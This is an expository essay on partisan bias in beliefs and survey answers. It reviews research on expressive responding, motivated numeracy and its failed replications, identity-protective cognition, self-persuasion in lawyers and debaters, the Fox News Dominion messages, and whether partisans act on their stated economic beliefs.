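Malka and Adelman argue there is little evidence of widespread misreporting on the subjects that divide the parties most. The early payment experiments mostly asked about matters that were not in open dispute, such as how much the government spent on debt payments, and the partisan gaps were only 9 to 15 points. Peterson and Iyengar asked about more divisive claims, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced the gaps by about a third, compared with more than half in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues.

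Payment had even less effect on beliefs about COVID-19. In another study by Peterson and Iyengar, the parties were up to 50 points apart on questions about the disease, and neither 25 cents nor $1 narrowed the gaps. In a separate experiment in 2020, Democrats predicted more cases for April than Republicans did, and payment did not reduce the difference.

These results support Malka and Adelman's view that most of the disagreement remains when people have a reason to be accurate. But a third of a 30-to-50-point gap is 10 to 17 points, which is a larger reduction than payment produced in the early experiments. On divisive subjects, expressive responding may therefore account for a smaller share of the gap but still affect more answers. Some of the remaining gap could also be misreporting by people for whom expressing party loyalty is worth more than a dollar.

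An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews suggests that people become more partisan when their own answer matters less. The partisan gap was about 5 points when each person's answer alone decided whether they earned money, and about 13 points when a group voted and earned money only if the majority was right. One vote rarely decides the outcome, so voters could support their party with little risk of losing money, and they had less reason to think carefully.

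Part of the dispute is about what counts as expressive. Malka and Adelman call an answer expressive only if it conflicts with what the respondent privately believes, whereas the definition in the reanalysis also covers congenial inference. If Tom sincerely concludes that unemployment rose because he remembered only the layoffs, his answer is sincere under Malka and Adelman's definition but expressive under the other. Most partisan answers could therefore be sincere even if party loyalty has biased many of them.

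## How group identity shapes belief itself

Loyalty to a group can also change what a person privately believes, in which case even an anonymous survey would reveal no gap between what they believe and what they say. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term identity-protective cognition for reasoning that favors conclusions that keep a person in good standing with their group. Unlike a congenial inference, which people make on the spot, it can also shape beliefs they have held for years.

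### Why a biased belief can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about climate change, because one person's votes, purchases and conversations barely affect the climate or government policy. But someone who disagrees with friends and neighbours about it can lose their trust, and perhaps even work.

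Suppose climate change will cost Sam $100,000, and there is a one in 100 million chance that his believing the truth will lead to a policy that prevents that loss. An accurate belief is then worth a tenth of a cent to him, so he is worse off if he loses even one friend over it. But if the policy would save 100 million people $100,000 each, Sam's accurate belief is worth $100,000 to them combined. When everyone is in Sam's position, biased beliefs can benefit each person who holds them and still leave the whole country worse off.

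Sam doesn't have to make this calculation, because in Kahan's account the bias is unconscious. It is also rare, since few facts become symbols of loyalty. For example, Kahan and colleagues note that Americans are not divided over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

A mistaken belief can sometimes seriously harm the person who holds it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which some conservative groups in the US came to reject as a mark of membership. Refusing a vaccine could be fatal, so it is hard to argue that opposing vaccines served the individual members.

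People can also overestimate how harshly their own group would punish dissent. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) cites studies in which US partisans expected more backlash from their own side for voicing a dissenting opinion than they would have faced. The average overestimate was about 0.87 standard deviations. Some identity-protective reasoning may therefore guard against a penalty that is partly imagined.

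### The same numbers as skin cream and gun control

A simpler explanation for disputes about scientific facts is that many people don't understand the evidence. If so, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 1,111 US adults, who took a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then read about a fictional study and saw its results in a table. This was one version:

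| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| No ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. The numbers support the ban, because crime rose in a larger share of the cities without one. At a glance, though, the ban can seem to have increased crime, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had one and fell in only 75. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the ban look harmful to anyone who worked out the proportions. The researchers told the rest that the numbers came from a trial of a skin rash cream, and swapped the headings for some of them too.

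Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly, and political views made no clear difference. When it was about guns, only 57% of that group answered correctly.

People did better on the gun problem when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for partisans with low numeracy and 45 points for those with high numeracy. They called the pattern motivated numeracy. The 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be much smaller.

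Kahan and colleagues think numerate people use their skill selectively. Suppose Ruth, a conservative who is good with numbers, glances at a table that seems to favour the ban. She dislikes this conclusion, so she works out the proportions and finds that the ban did harm. When another table seems at a glance to show that the ban did harm, she doesn't work out the proportions and gets it wrong. Someone who can't work them out has to accept the first impression even when they dislike it.

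Glüer-Pagin and Spectre object that this is not motivated reasoning as Kahan defines it, which requires people to change the weight they give to evidence because of what it implies. Ruth interprets the proportions correctly when she works them out, and her politics affect only whether she makes the effort. If she often skipped the work for political reasons, her beliefs would still drift toward her party's position. Asking her to check every table might cure her bias, but it would do nothing for someone who understands an unwelcome result and then dismisses it.

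### Attempts to repeat the numeracy effect

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing motivated numeracy. In an email that appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan disputed one early failure, arguing that the new study differed from the original in sample size and in how much its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. His objection is reasonable, because a small sample with few highly numerate people could easily miss the effect.

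Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to meet it. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel representative of the US population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the same figures as the original study but assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

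Stagnaro and colleagues found that participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political identity. This bias was no larger among more numerate people. A given increase in numeracy went with an 11.1-point gain in accuracy when the right answer was welcome and an 11.0-point gain when it was unwelcome.

On gun control, the original topic, political identity shifted accuracy by 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and by 2 points among those above it. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Taxation was the only topic with a pattern like Kahan's, and it was not statistically significant either.

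Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. They class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list it among the studies that did not find the effect. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other aspects of the pandemic. Democrats and Republicans interpreted them about equally well, so even the basic bias does not appear on every divisive topic.

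Later work still does not support the original claim. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) repeated the skin-cream and gun-control experiment with 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk. They found motivated numeracy when they grouped participants by their prior views on gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. This suggests that existing opinions on the topic may matter more than party loyalty.

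Yu and Opfer also drew the data as shaded lines, so people could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, and the improvement did not depend on whether the results suited people's politics. Confusing tables therefore probably caused many of the wrong answers in these experiments. The evidence still supports a modest bias toward welcome conclusions on some topics, but not the popular idea that being good with numbers makes that bias worse.

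### Following a party against one's ideology

People may also adopt an opinion because their party holds it. This is hard to detect in ordinary surveys because most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so party and ideology usually predict the same opinions. Researchers can separate the two influences by telling people that their party supports a policy that goes against their ideology.

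*The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) reports that some people endorse policies they would otherwise oppose when they learn that their party supports them. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found this effect with welfare policy in 2003. A liberal who normally favours generous benefits might accept strict limits on them if the Democrats propose the limits. Cohen's result suggests that stated ideology can be a poor guide to which policies people will support once they know where the parties stand.

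Donald Trump had backed both liberal and conservative policies on the same issues, so Barber and Pope (2019) could truthfully attribute either kind to him. If Republicans become more supportive of a liberal policy when they learn that Trump favours it, conservative principles can't be the reason. Williams cites this study and Cohen's as experimental confirmation that party loyalty influences political beliefs. Studies that follow the same people over time also suggest that it does, and some partisans change their views quickly when their party switches position.

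But people also consider what a policy would do. Druckman and Lupia, in *Preference Change in Competitive Political Environments*, cite a 2011 study by the political scientist John Bullock in which people learned both a policy's details and which party supported it. The details affected their attitudes at least as much as the party's position did. Party labels may therefore matter most when people know little else about a policy.

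Following a party doesn't have to involve bias either. Someone without time to study welfare policy may reasonably defer to politicians who share their values, much as a patient defers to a doctor. This shortcut can mislead people who have nothing to gain from being wrong. In another study that Druckman and Lupia describe, people guessed how their senators had voted. When a senator had broken with their party, well-informed people were more likely to guess wrong, presumably because they knew the party's usual position.

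### How sensible people can reach different conclusions

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on political bias have a common weakness. The conclusions that partisans supposedly want to reach are usually ones they already believe, and existing beliefs should affect how anyone interprets new evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, makes this clear. For a claim C and some evidence E,

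odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E if C is true)/P(E if C is false)

Suppose Dana and Eli read a report that a gun ban reduced crime. Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that such bans work, or odds of 4 to 1. Eli thinks the chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Both consider such a report four times as likely to appear if bans work as if they don't. After reading it, Dana's odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, and Eli's to 1 to 1, or 50%. If both update correctly, they will still disagree.

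If Eli thinks the newspaper would have printed this story whether or not bans work, the last fraction is 1 and he stays at 20%. He would also stay at 20% if he privately recognised the report as good evidence but unconsciously discounted it because his friends oppose gun control. Only the second case is identity-protective cognition, but Eli would give the same survey answer in both.

Many well-known findings could be explained either by what people want to believe or by their prior beliefs. Kahan showed people the same protest and described it either as opposing abortion or as supporting gay rights. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. They may have seen what they wanted to see, or they may have interpreted an unclear scene using different prior beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves. A review by Ditto and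 colleagues pooled 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, that compared reactions to similar information favouring one side or the other. Adding more such experiments makes the estimate of the difference in reactions more precise but does not explain why it occurs.

A wish to be right can lead people to trust their own party more than the other. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may infer that fellow partisans are more likely to be correct. Someone who knows little about climate science has to rely on others, and could end up badly wrong by trusting the wrong people in good faith.

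The psychologist Keith Stanovich replies that motivated reasoning produced people's different starting beliefs. This may be true, but Williams points out that an experiment that begins with those beliefs can't show where they came from. Stagnaro and colleagues measured participants' prior beliefs about each topic, and controlling for them reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. The small reduction counts against the rival account, though not decisively, because a few survey answers can't capture everything a person already believes.

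### Designs that can tell bias from prior belief

A better approach is to assign the loyalty at random, as Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did with more than 600 Americans in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that seemed to place them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the researchers had assigned them by chance. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true. Random assignment should have made the teams equally knowledgeable about both countries.

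The researchers separated people's ability to tell true statements from false ones from their general readiness to accept a statement. If H is the share of true statements a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, the usual formulas are

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose someone on Team Spain accepts 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones that flatter Spain, but 60% and 30% of those that flatter Greece. Their sensitivity is 0.78 in both cases. Their threshold is −0.14 for Spain and 0.14 for Greece, so they demand less evidence for statements that favour their own team.

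Hubeny and colleagues found this kind of shift in thresholds, and differences in knowledge can't explain it because the teams began with the same knowledge. However, some participants may have given answers that favoured their team without believing them. Participants also had no friends or jobs to lose by doubting that Spain has more Nobel laureates, so the experiment does not test Kahan's claim that people are protecting themselves from social penalties. It is still good evidence that even a trivial loyalty can bias people's judgements.

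Another design can use real parties because it cancels out the effect of prior beliefs. Suppose a researcher asks Eli for a number that he thinks the true crime figure is equally likely to be above or below. A computer then randomly picks either a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and the source reports that the true figure is above Eli's number. By Eli's own estimate, both sources were equally likely to report this, so the message gives him no reason to trust the source more or less. If he trusts it more when the message suits his party, his prior beliefs about crime can't be the reason. Williams cites Thaler (2022), which tries to separate prior beliefs from motives, and considers its evidence for partisan motivated reasoning compelling.

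### Beliefs as badges of membership

If group loyalty does bias belief, it may be because people draw conclusions about others from their beliefs. Philosophers such as Eric Funkhouser, Daniel Williams and Neil Van Leeuwen have explored the idea that beliefs have social functions as well as guiding action. One such function is to show others whose side a person is on.

An absurd claim can signal group membership better than a plausible one. Suppose 90% of a group's members and 60% of outsiders say that taxes are too high. If a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a member or an outsider, hearing this claim should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of membership from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose 30% of members and only 1% of outsiders say that a secret society runs the tax office. Hearing that claim instead should raise the estimate to 97%. Few people would arrive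 at the claim independently, so repeating it is strong evidence of loyalty. Repeating it may also make the speaker look foolish to outsiders, and group members can take the speaker's willingness to accept this as a sign of commitment.

This explains why someone might *say* something absurd, but not why they would believe it, since a convincing liar would get the same benefit. The Republicans who picked the visibly smaller inauguration crowd as the larger one may have been showing loyalty without believing their answer. However, a sincere belief is easier to defend and leaves no lie for others to detect, which is also why people may persuade themselves of what they benefit from arguing. Van Leeuwen suggests that some religious and ideological convictions are a different attitude from ordinary factual belief. A person could then be sincerely committed to a strange claim without relying on it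 in everyday life.

Williams's own theory puts more weight on persuasion than on display. He compares partisans to press secretaries, who look for the best available case for their side. This helps explain why people sometimes hold beliefs that distress them, since supporters of the opposition can use bad news about the economy against the government. It also predicts limits on what partisans will believe, because denying the obvious rarely persuades anyone. Persuasion and display should favour different kinds of belief, since persuasion needs claims that outsiders might accept, while a badge of group loyalty works best when outsiders would reject it.

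The Partygate scandal, over gatherings in the British government during COVID-19 lockdowns, offers some evidence of limits to how much party loyalty shapes belief. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a video that emerged unexpectedly during a national survey. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower after the video's release. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for biased reasoning when evidence of serious misconduct is clear and there is little doubt who was responsible.

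The badge theory would be weakened if group members trusted people no more for making an absurd claim than a plausible one, because the absurd claim would then have no special value as a signal. Researchers could test this by letting members decide how much real money to entrust to people who had made each kind of claim. The theory would also be weakened if people held on to a badge just as firmly after their group had stopped caring about it.

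Some partisans quickly adopt their party's new position, which fits the badge theory but could also mean that they trust the party's judgement. To separate these explanations, researchers could create two groups, assign each a factual claim by coin toss, and tell everyone how they did it. Members would then have no reason to think their group's claim more likely to be true. If they came to believe it anyway, and still chose it in private when they could earn money for accuracy, trust could not explain the change. If they endorsed it only in front of the group, they would be using it as a badge without changing what they believed. If they did neither, even when the group rewarded loyalty, that would be evidence against the theory.

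## Pay, professional role and self-persuasion

Pay and professional duty can change what people say, what they believe, or both. A salesperson on commission may praise a product they privately think is poor, or may come to believe it is good, and customers hear the same praise either way.

### What Fox News staff wrote in private

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, some of his lawyers claimed that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had helped steal it. Dominion sued Fox News over 20 statements, 17 made on air and three posted on the Twitter account of the host Lou Dobbs. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023), the statements accused Dominion of rigging the election, changing votes with an algorithm, belonging to a company founded in Venezuela to rig elections for Hugo Chávez, and paying kickbacks to officials.

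The lawsuit forced Fox to hand over internal messages, so the court record shows what some staff wrote to one another at the time. On 13 November, Fox's own research department concluded that claims about Dominion switching or deleting votes were "100% false". Six days later, the host Tucker Carlson told another host, Laura Ingraham, that "Sidney Powell is lying", referring to one of the lawyers making the claims. Ingraham replied that Powell was "a complete nut". Sean Hannity, who had Powell on his show on 30 November, later testified, "I did not believe it for one second", and said he had been waiting for proof.

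The messages also show why staff might have hesitated to contradict the claims on air. Fox had angered many viewers by projecting before any other network that Joe Biden would win Arizona. By 15 November, its daytime audience had fallen by 34% and its prime-time audience by 37%. Audiences often shrink after an election, but the daytime audience of its competitor Newsmax grew from 57,000 to 329,000 over the same period. When a Fox reporter fact-checked a Trump tweet about Dominion, Carlson wrote to Hannity that she should be fired, and mentioned the falling share price. Hannity told his team that "respecting this audience whether we agree or not is critical". A producer answered that the show's best minutes the week before had been about voting irregularities.

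In January 2021, Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company, passed on a suggestion that the three prime-time hosts say on air that Biden had won. Suzanne Scott, the head of Fox News, wrote to a colleague that the hosts were "all there", apparently meaning that they already accepted the result, but that the network had to be careful about "pissing off the viewers". This is good evidence that commercial concerns kept people from saying what they believed. It is weaker evidence that they stated things they thought were false, because some of the disputed claims came from guests. On Carlson's show, for example, they came from Mike Lindell, a major advertiser. Carlson testified that he had not expected Lindell to bring up voting machines, although notes for the show had mentioned them.

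Other hosts seem to have been sincere. Dobbs testified that he had believed the election was stolen and still did, and Maria Bartiromo wrote in a text message, "This was fraud." Viewers could therefore hear the same claim on a show whether or not its host believed it.

In March 2023, the court ruled that none of the statements about Dominion were true and that Fox News had published them. It left a jury to decide whether the people responsible had known the statements were false or had recklessly disregarded the truth. Fox settled for $787.5 million before the jury heard the case, so no court found that any particular host had lied. Fox had argued that it was covering newsworthy allegations while it waited for evidence, and that ratings did not drive its revenue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Fox also accused Dominion of cherry-picking the messages and taking them out of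 context.

Private messages can misrepresent belief too, since a host may want to look shrewd to a colleague. But these messages contradicted what the network's audience wanted to hear, and the writers probably did not expect anyone outside Fox to read them. One case can't show how common such gaps are in the news business. The messages became public only because Dominion sued, and few companies have to disclose what their staff say in private.

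### Believing one's own pitch

In the 1970s, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story, and may look nervous or slip up. Someone who believes the story doesn't have these problems. False beliefs can lead to bad decisions, though, so self-deception should benefit people only when they gain more from persuading others than they lose from being wrong.

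If Trivers is right, people's private beliefs should shift when they expect to have to persuade someone, and the shift should make them more convincing. But a shift alone would not prove the hypothesis. Someone preparing a case looks for arguments on one side, and may then overrate that side because those arguments come to mind. This would bias their beliefs even if it didn't help them persuade anyone.

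### Plaintiffs and defendants

Some of the best-known evidence that a role can change beliefs comes from experiments on legal bargaining. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students and randomly made one member of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had used them to decide the case. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the defendant would pay whatever the judge had awarded.

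Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn money or course credit for a close guess. Even with this reward for accuracy, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the gap was about 70% of the award.

The researchers asked another group of students to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In this group the gap was only $4,676, which could easily be due to chance, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. This suggests that the students who made no list had mostly overlooked these weaknesses. If they had been exaggerating on purpose, a list should have made less difference, although some students may have moderated their guesses because they could tell what the researchers hoped to see. In earlier research, warning people about the bias did not help. Those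 who were warned expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an earlier version of the experiment that shows where the bias comes from. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence, and others only after reading it and guessing the award. All the pairs knew their roles when they negotiated, but those who had read the evidence with a side in mind more often failed to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment and got largely similar results, though the effect on people's judgements was only about half as large.

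Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among law students and lawyers who took on a client's case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a Pennsylvania field study that found biased ideas of fairness among negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards. But these negotiators chose their careers and may have answered strategically, so the study is weaker evidence that the job changed their beliefs.

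### Overconfidence before an interview

A more direct test of Trivers's hypothesis is to ask people about themselves before they have to impress someone. In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave people an intelligence test and asked them privately how likely they were to be among the top two in a randomly chosen group. Some already knew that they could later earn money by convincing other participants, who acted as employers, that they had done well, while the control group did not know about any such opportunity.

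To encourage honest answers, the researchers let people win a prize either by being in the top two or through a lottery. Each person stated the chance of winning at which the lottery would be just as attractive as relying on their test result. In the usual version of this method, the computer then draws a chance at random. If it is higher than the person's answer, they play the lottery at that chance, and otherwise they win only if they are in the top two. Suppose Nina thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top two but says 70%. If the computer draws 60%, she has to rely on her test result and misses the lottery's better chance of winning. Understating her confidence could also reduce her chance of winning.

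People who expected to persuade an employer put their chances about 6 percentage points higher than the control group did, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The method penalises an exaggeration of this size only slightly, but nobody stood to gain from exaggerating, since the employers did not see these answers. The researchers then gave people partly random feedback, so some became more confident through luck. This extra confidence made them more persuasive in the interviews, as Trivers's hypothesis predicts.

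Similarly, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to have to persuade others in writing overestimated their own performance more than those who did not. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. Confidence rose by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so the effect may depend a good deal on the task.

Commissions can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 99 people, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment. When the advisers later chose an investment for themselves, those offered the commission were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to pick that investment. An adviser who was only pretending to like it would have had no reason to choose it.

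### Debaters and the side they draw

Competitive debating lets researchers study self-persuasion among people who argue often and want to win. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed the debaters just before they spoke.

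One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the passport-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would help the side that regretted free movement. Across all motions, people arguing in favour rated facts that helped their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the results. When debaters divided money between charities, the side they had drawn made no clear difference before the debate and only a small one afterwards.

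Debaters could win a cash prize, and their chance of winning it depended on how accurate their answers were. If r is the stated probability that a claim is true, written as a fraction, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false. For someone who privately thinks the probability is p, the expected chance is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

This is highest when r = p, so an honest report pays best. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly change the gap between the two sides. On factual questions, the gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the drop could be due to chance.

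The tenfold increase in the prize is a weaker test of sincerity than it seems, because a debater's expected loss grows with the square of the exaggeration. A debater who exaggerated by 4 points would lose only 0.16 percentage points of their chance of winning, worth 8 cents when the prize was €50. One who exaggerated by 20 points would lose €2 on average. The larger prize could therefore have discouraged a few large exaggerations, but not widespread small ones. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect on the answers to either question.

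Other results suggest that the beliefs were sincere. At the two online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day, after the debaters had argued about other subjects, and about 80% of the gap measured after the debates remained. Debaters were also willing to acknowledge the other side's case. After an hour of debate, they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side, up from 2.8 beforehand, but the gap in beliefs had not clearly narrowed. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias on the factual questions as less experienced ones, but were just as biased in their confidence that their side would win.

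The average effect was about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have chosen especially divisive topics for the laboratory, or that journals may have favoured studies with large effects. The shift is still notable because it took only 15 minutes and the debaters knew their side had been assigned at random. A lawyer or lobbyist may argue for the same side for years, but the study can't show whether the effect would keep growing.

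The debates do not settle why self-persuasion happens. Debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched their assigned side, which fits Trivers's hypothesis, but they may also have known more good arguments for that side. Preparing more arguments for one's own side explained part of the shift in beliefs. This fits the simpler explanation, as does the success of asking plaintiffs and defendants to list the weaknesses in their own cases. The interview experiment is better evidence that confidence helps people persuade others, because the researchers varied confidence at random.

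### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect a convenient belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed this in 2007 by having people choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When people could see all the amounts, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

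In another version, people could see only their own payments. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and if they were reversed, option A was better for both. The person choosing could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. When the stranger's payments were the same as before, only 38% chose B. Many people who would have been generous if they had seen the consequences seem to have taken the extra dollar when they could avoid seeing them.

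The experiment was small, with 19 people choosing in the first version and 32 in the second, but later research supports the main result. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people from similar experiments. On average, 40% of people chose not to find out, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

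Some people avoid the information for reasons other than protecting their self-image. They may not care about the stranger, or they may not want to bother clicking. If these were the only reasons, giving everyone the information should not lead many more of the people who don't care to choose generously. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested the motive more directly by comparing the usual choice with similar ones in which people's image was not at stake. In experiments with more than 6,000 people, they found that image concerns caused some of the avoidance, but much less than researchers had assumed.

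Someone who avoids the information can honestly say they did not know they were hurting anyone. Promising them anonymity would not change this answer, and paying them for accuracy would at best give them a reason to look. A manager who never asks how a supplier treats its workers is in a similar position.

### Why privacy and payment fail once a belief has moved

Suppose two financial advisers, Leo and Priya, each rate a fund at 40 out of 100. Their employer then offers them a commission for selling it. Leo still thinks it deserves 40 but tells clients it deserves 60. Priya spends weeks preparing sales pitches, comes to think it deserves 60, and tells clients so.

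In an anonymous survey, Leo says 40 and Priya says 60. A large enough reward for accuracy would produce the same answers, because each would report the rating they thought most likely to be right. A researcher comparing public and private answers would therefore find a 20-point gap for Leo and none for Priya, even though the commission raised both public ratings by 20 points. Neither a survey nor a list experiment can recover Priya's earlier private rating of 40, because she no longer holds it.

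Payment could still change Priya's belief if it made her look at the fund again. If she then noticed its high fees and lowered her rating to 50, that rating would reflect a new belief rather than one she had been hiding. Asking her to list the fund's weaknesses might work better, since it tells her what to look for.

To measure how much the commission changed Priya's belief, a researcher would need to have asked her before the employer offered it. Comparing advisers who were randomly offered a commission with advisers who were not would show the average shift, but not what any one adviser used to think. At the debating tournaments, the two sides moved away from neutral judges by about the same amount, so averaging their answers would cancel out much of the bias. Averaging would not work at Priya's firm, because everyone there earns a commission for selling the same fund.

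## Whether partisans act on what they say

A Republican who says that the economy is collapsing under a Democratic president has reason to save more and put off buying a car. If he buys the car anyway, he may not have meant what he said, or he may have meant it but expected his own job to be safe. Watching what people do when a mistake would hurt them can help distinguish these explanations, though different beliefs can lead to the same act.

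### When mistakes are cheap

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan offers a theory of when people will act on partisan beliefs. He argues that people indulge beliefs they find comforting or flattering when being wrong would do them little harm, and think more carefully as the potential harm to them grows. He calls this "rational irrationality". It differs from ordinary political ignorance because people actively avoid the truth rather than just not bothering to look for it.

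In a large election, a mistaken vote costs the voter almost nothing. If the better policy is worth D dollars to a voter, and p is the chance that one vote decides the result, voting for the worse policy has an expected cost of p × D dollars.

Suppose Grace gets $20 worth of enjoyment from believing that a tariff on foreign steel will make the country rich. The tariff would actually cost her $10,000. There is a referendum on it, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result. She is also thinking of moving $10,000 of savings from an index fund into a steel company's shares, which on the evidence will do 10% worse than the fund.

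| Decision | Loss if the bad outcome happens | Chance that her choice causes it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for the tariff | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 cent |
| Buying the steel shares | $1,000 | Certain | $1,000 |

The tariff would cost her ten times as much as the shares, but her vote is so unlikely to decide the referendum that the expected cost of voting mistakenly is 100,000 times smaller than the cost of investing mistakenly. According to Caplan's theory, she will keep her belief when she votes and drop it when she invests. The belief is worth $20 to her, so voting on it would cost her more than it is worth only if her vote had a better than 1 in 500 chance of deciding the referendum.

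Caplan thinks people believe what feels best by default, without making this calculation, and keep their rationality on "standby" for occasions when an error would hurt. He gives the example of economics students who get angry when he tells them that high wages can cause unemployment, but who don't ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for a job.

Another of his examples is Stalin's government, which objected on ideological grounds to both modern genetics and modern physics. Thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their jobs, and Soviet farming suffered. But when the political head of the atomic project asked whether relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted Marxism, its chief scientist answered that rejecting them would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin could tolerate hunger in the countryside, but he wanted the bomb, so the physicists kept their freedom. He may have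 been cynical about ideology all along, though Caplan notes that most biographers think he was fairly sincere.

Critics point out that many people vote and avoid minor parties so as not to waste their votes, which suggests they think a single vote might matter. Caplan replies that poll taxes once reduced turnout a good deal, so people can't have thought their votes were worth much. Neither argument is decisive, because people may vote out of duty, and poor people may have valued voting but been unable to pay the tax.

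The theory is also hard to refute. If partisans don't act on a belief, a defender can say they had enough at stake to think again, and if they do act on it, that they had too little. The theory is more useful for choosing which decisions to study, namely those whose consequences fall mostly on the person who makes them.

### Spending after elections

Partisans' answers about the economy change whenever the presidency changes parties, so if they acted on those answers, their spending should change too. Axios' *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024) reports that the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans between October and December 2024, as Donald Trump won a second term.

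In 2009, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber published evidence that partisans' spending is consistent with what they say. They used quarterly taxable sales to measure consumption in each county and found that, after presidential elections, it rose more, or fell less, in counties that had backed the winner.

McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalysed the data behind this result and found that the relationship disappeared when Texas in 1996 was excluded. Texas has 254 counties, more than any other state, so one odd year there can weigh heavily in a comparison of counties. McGrath also collected data on the next two presidential elections and found no effect.

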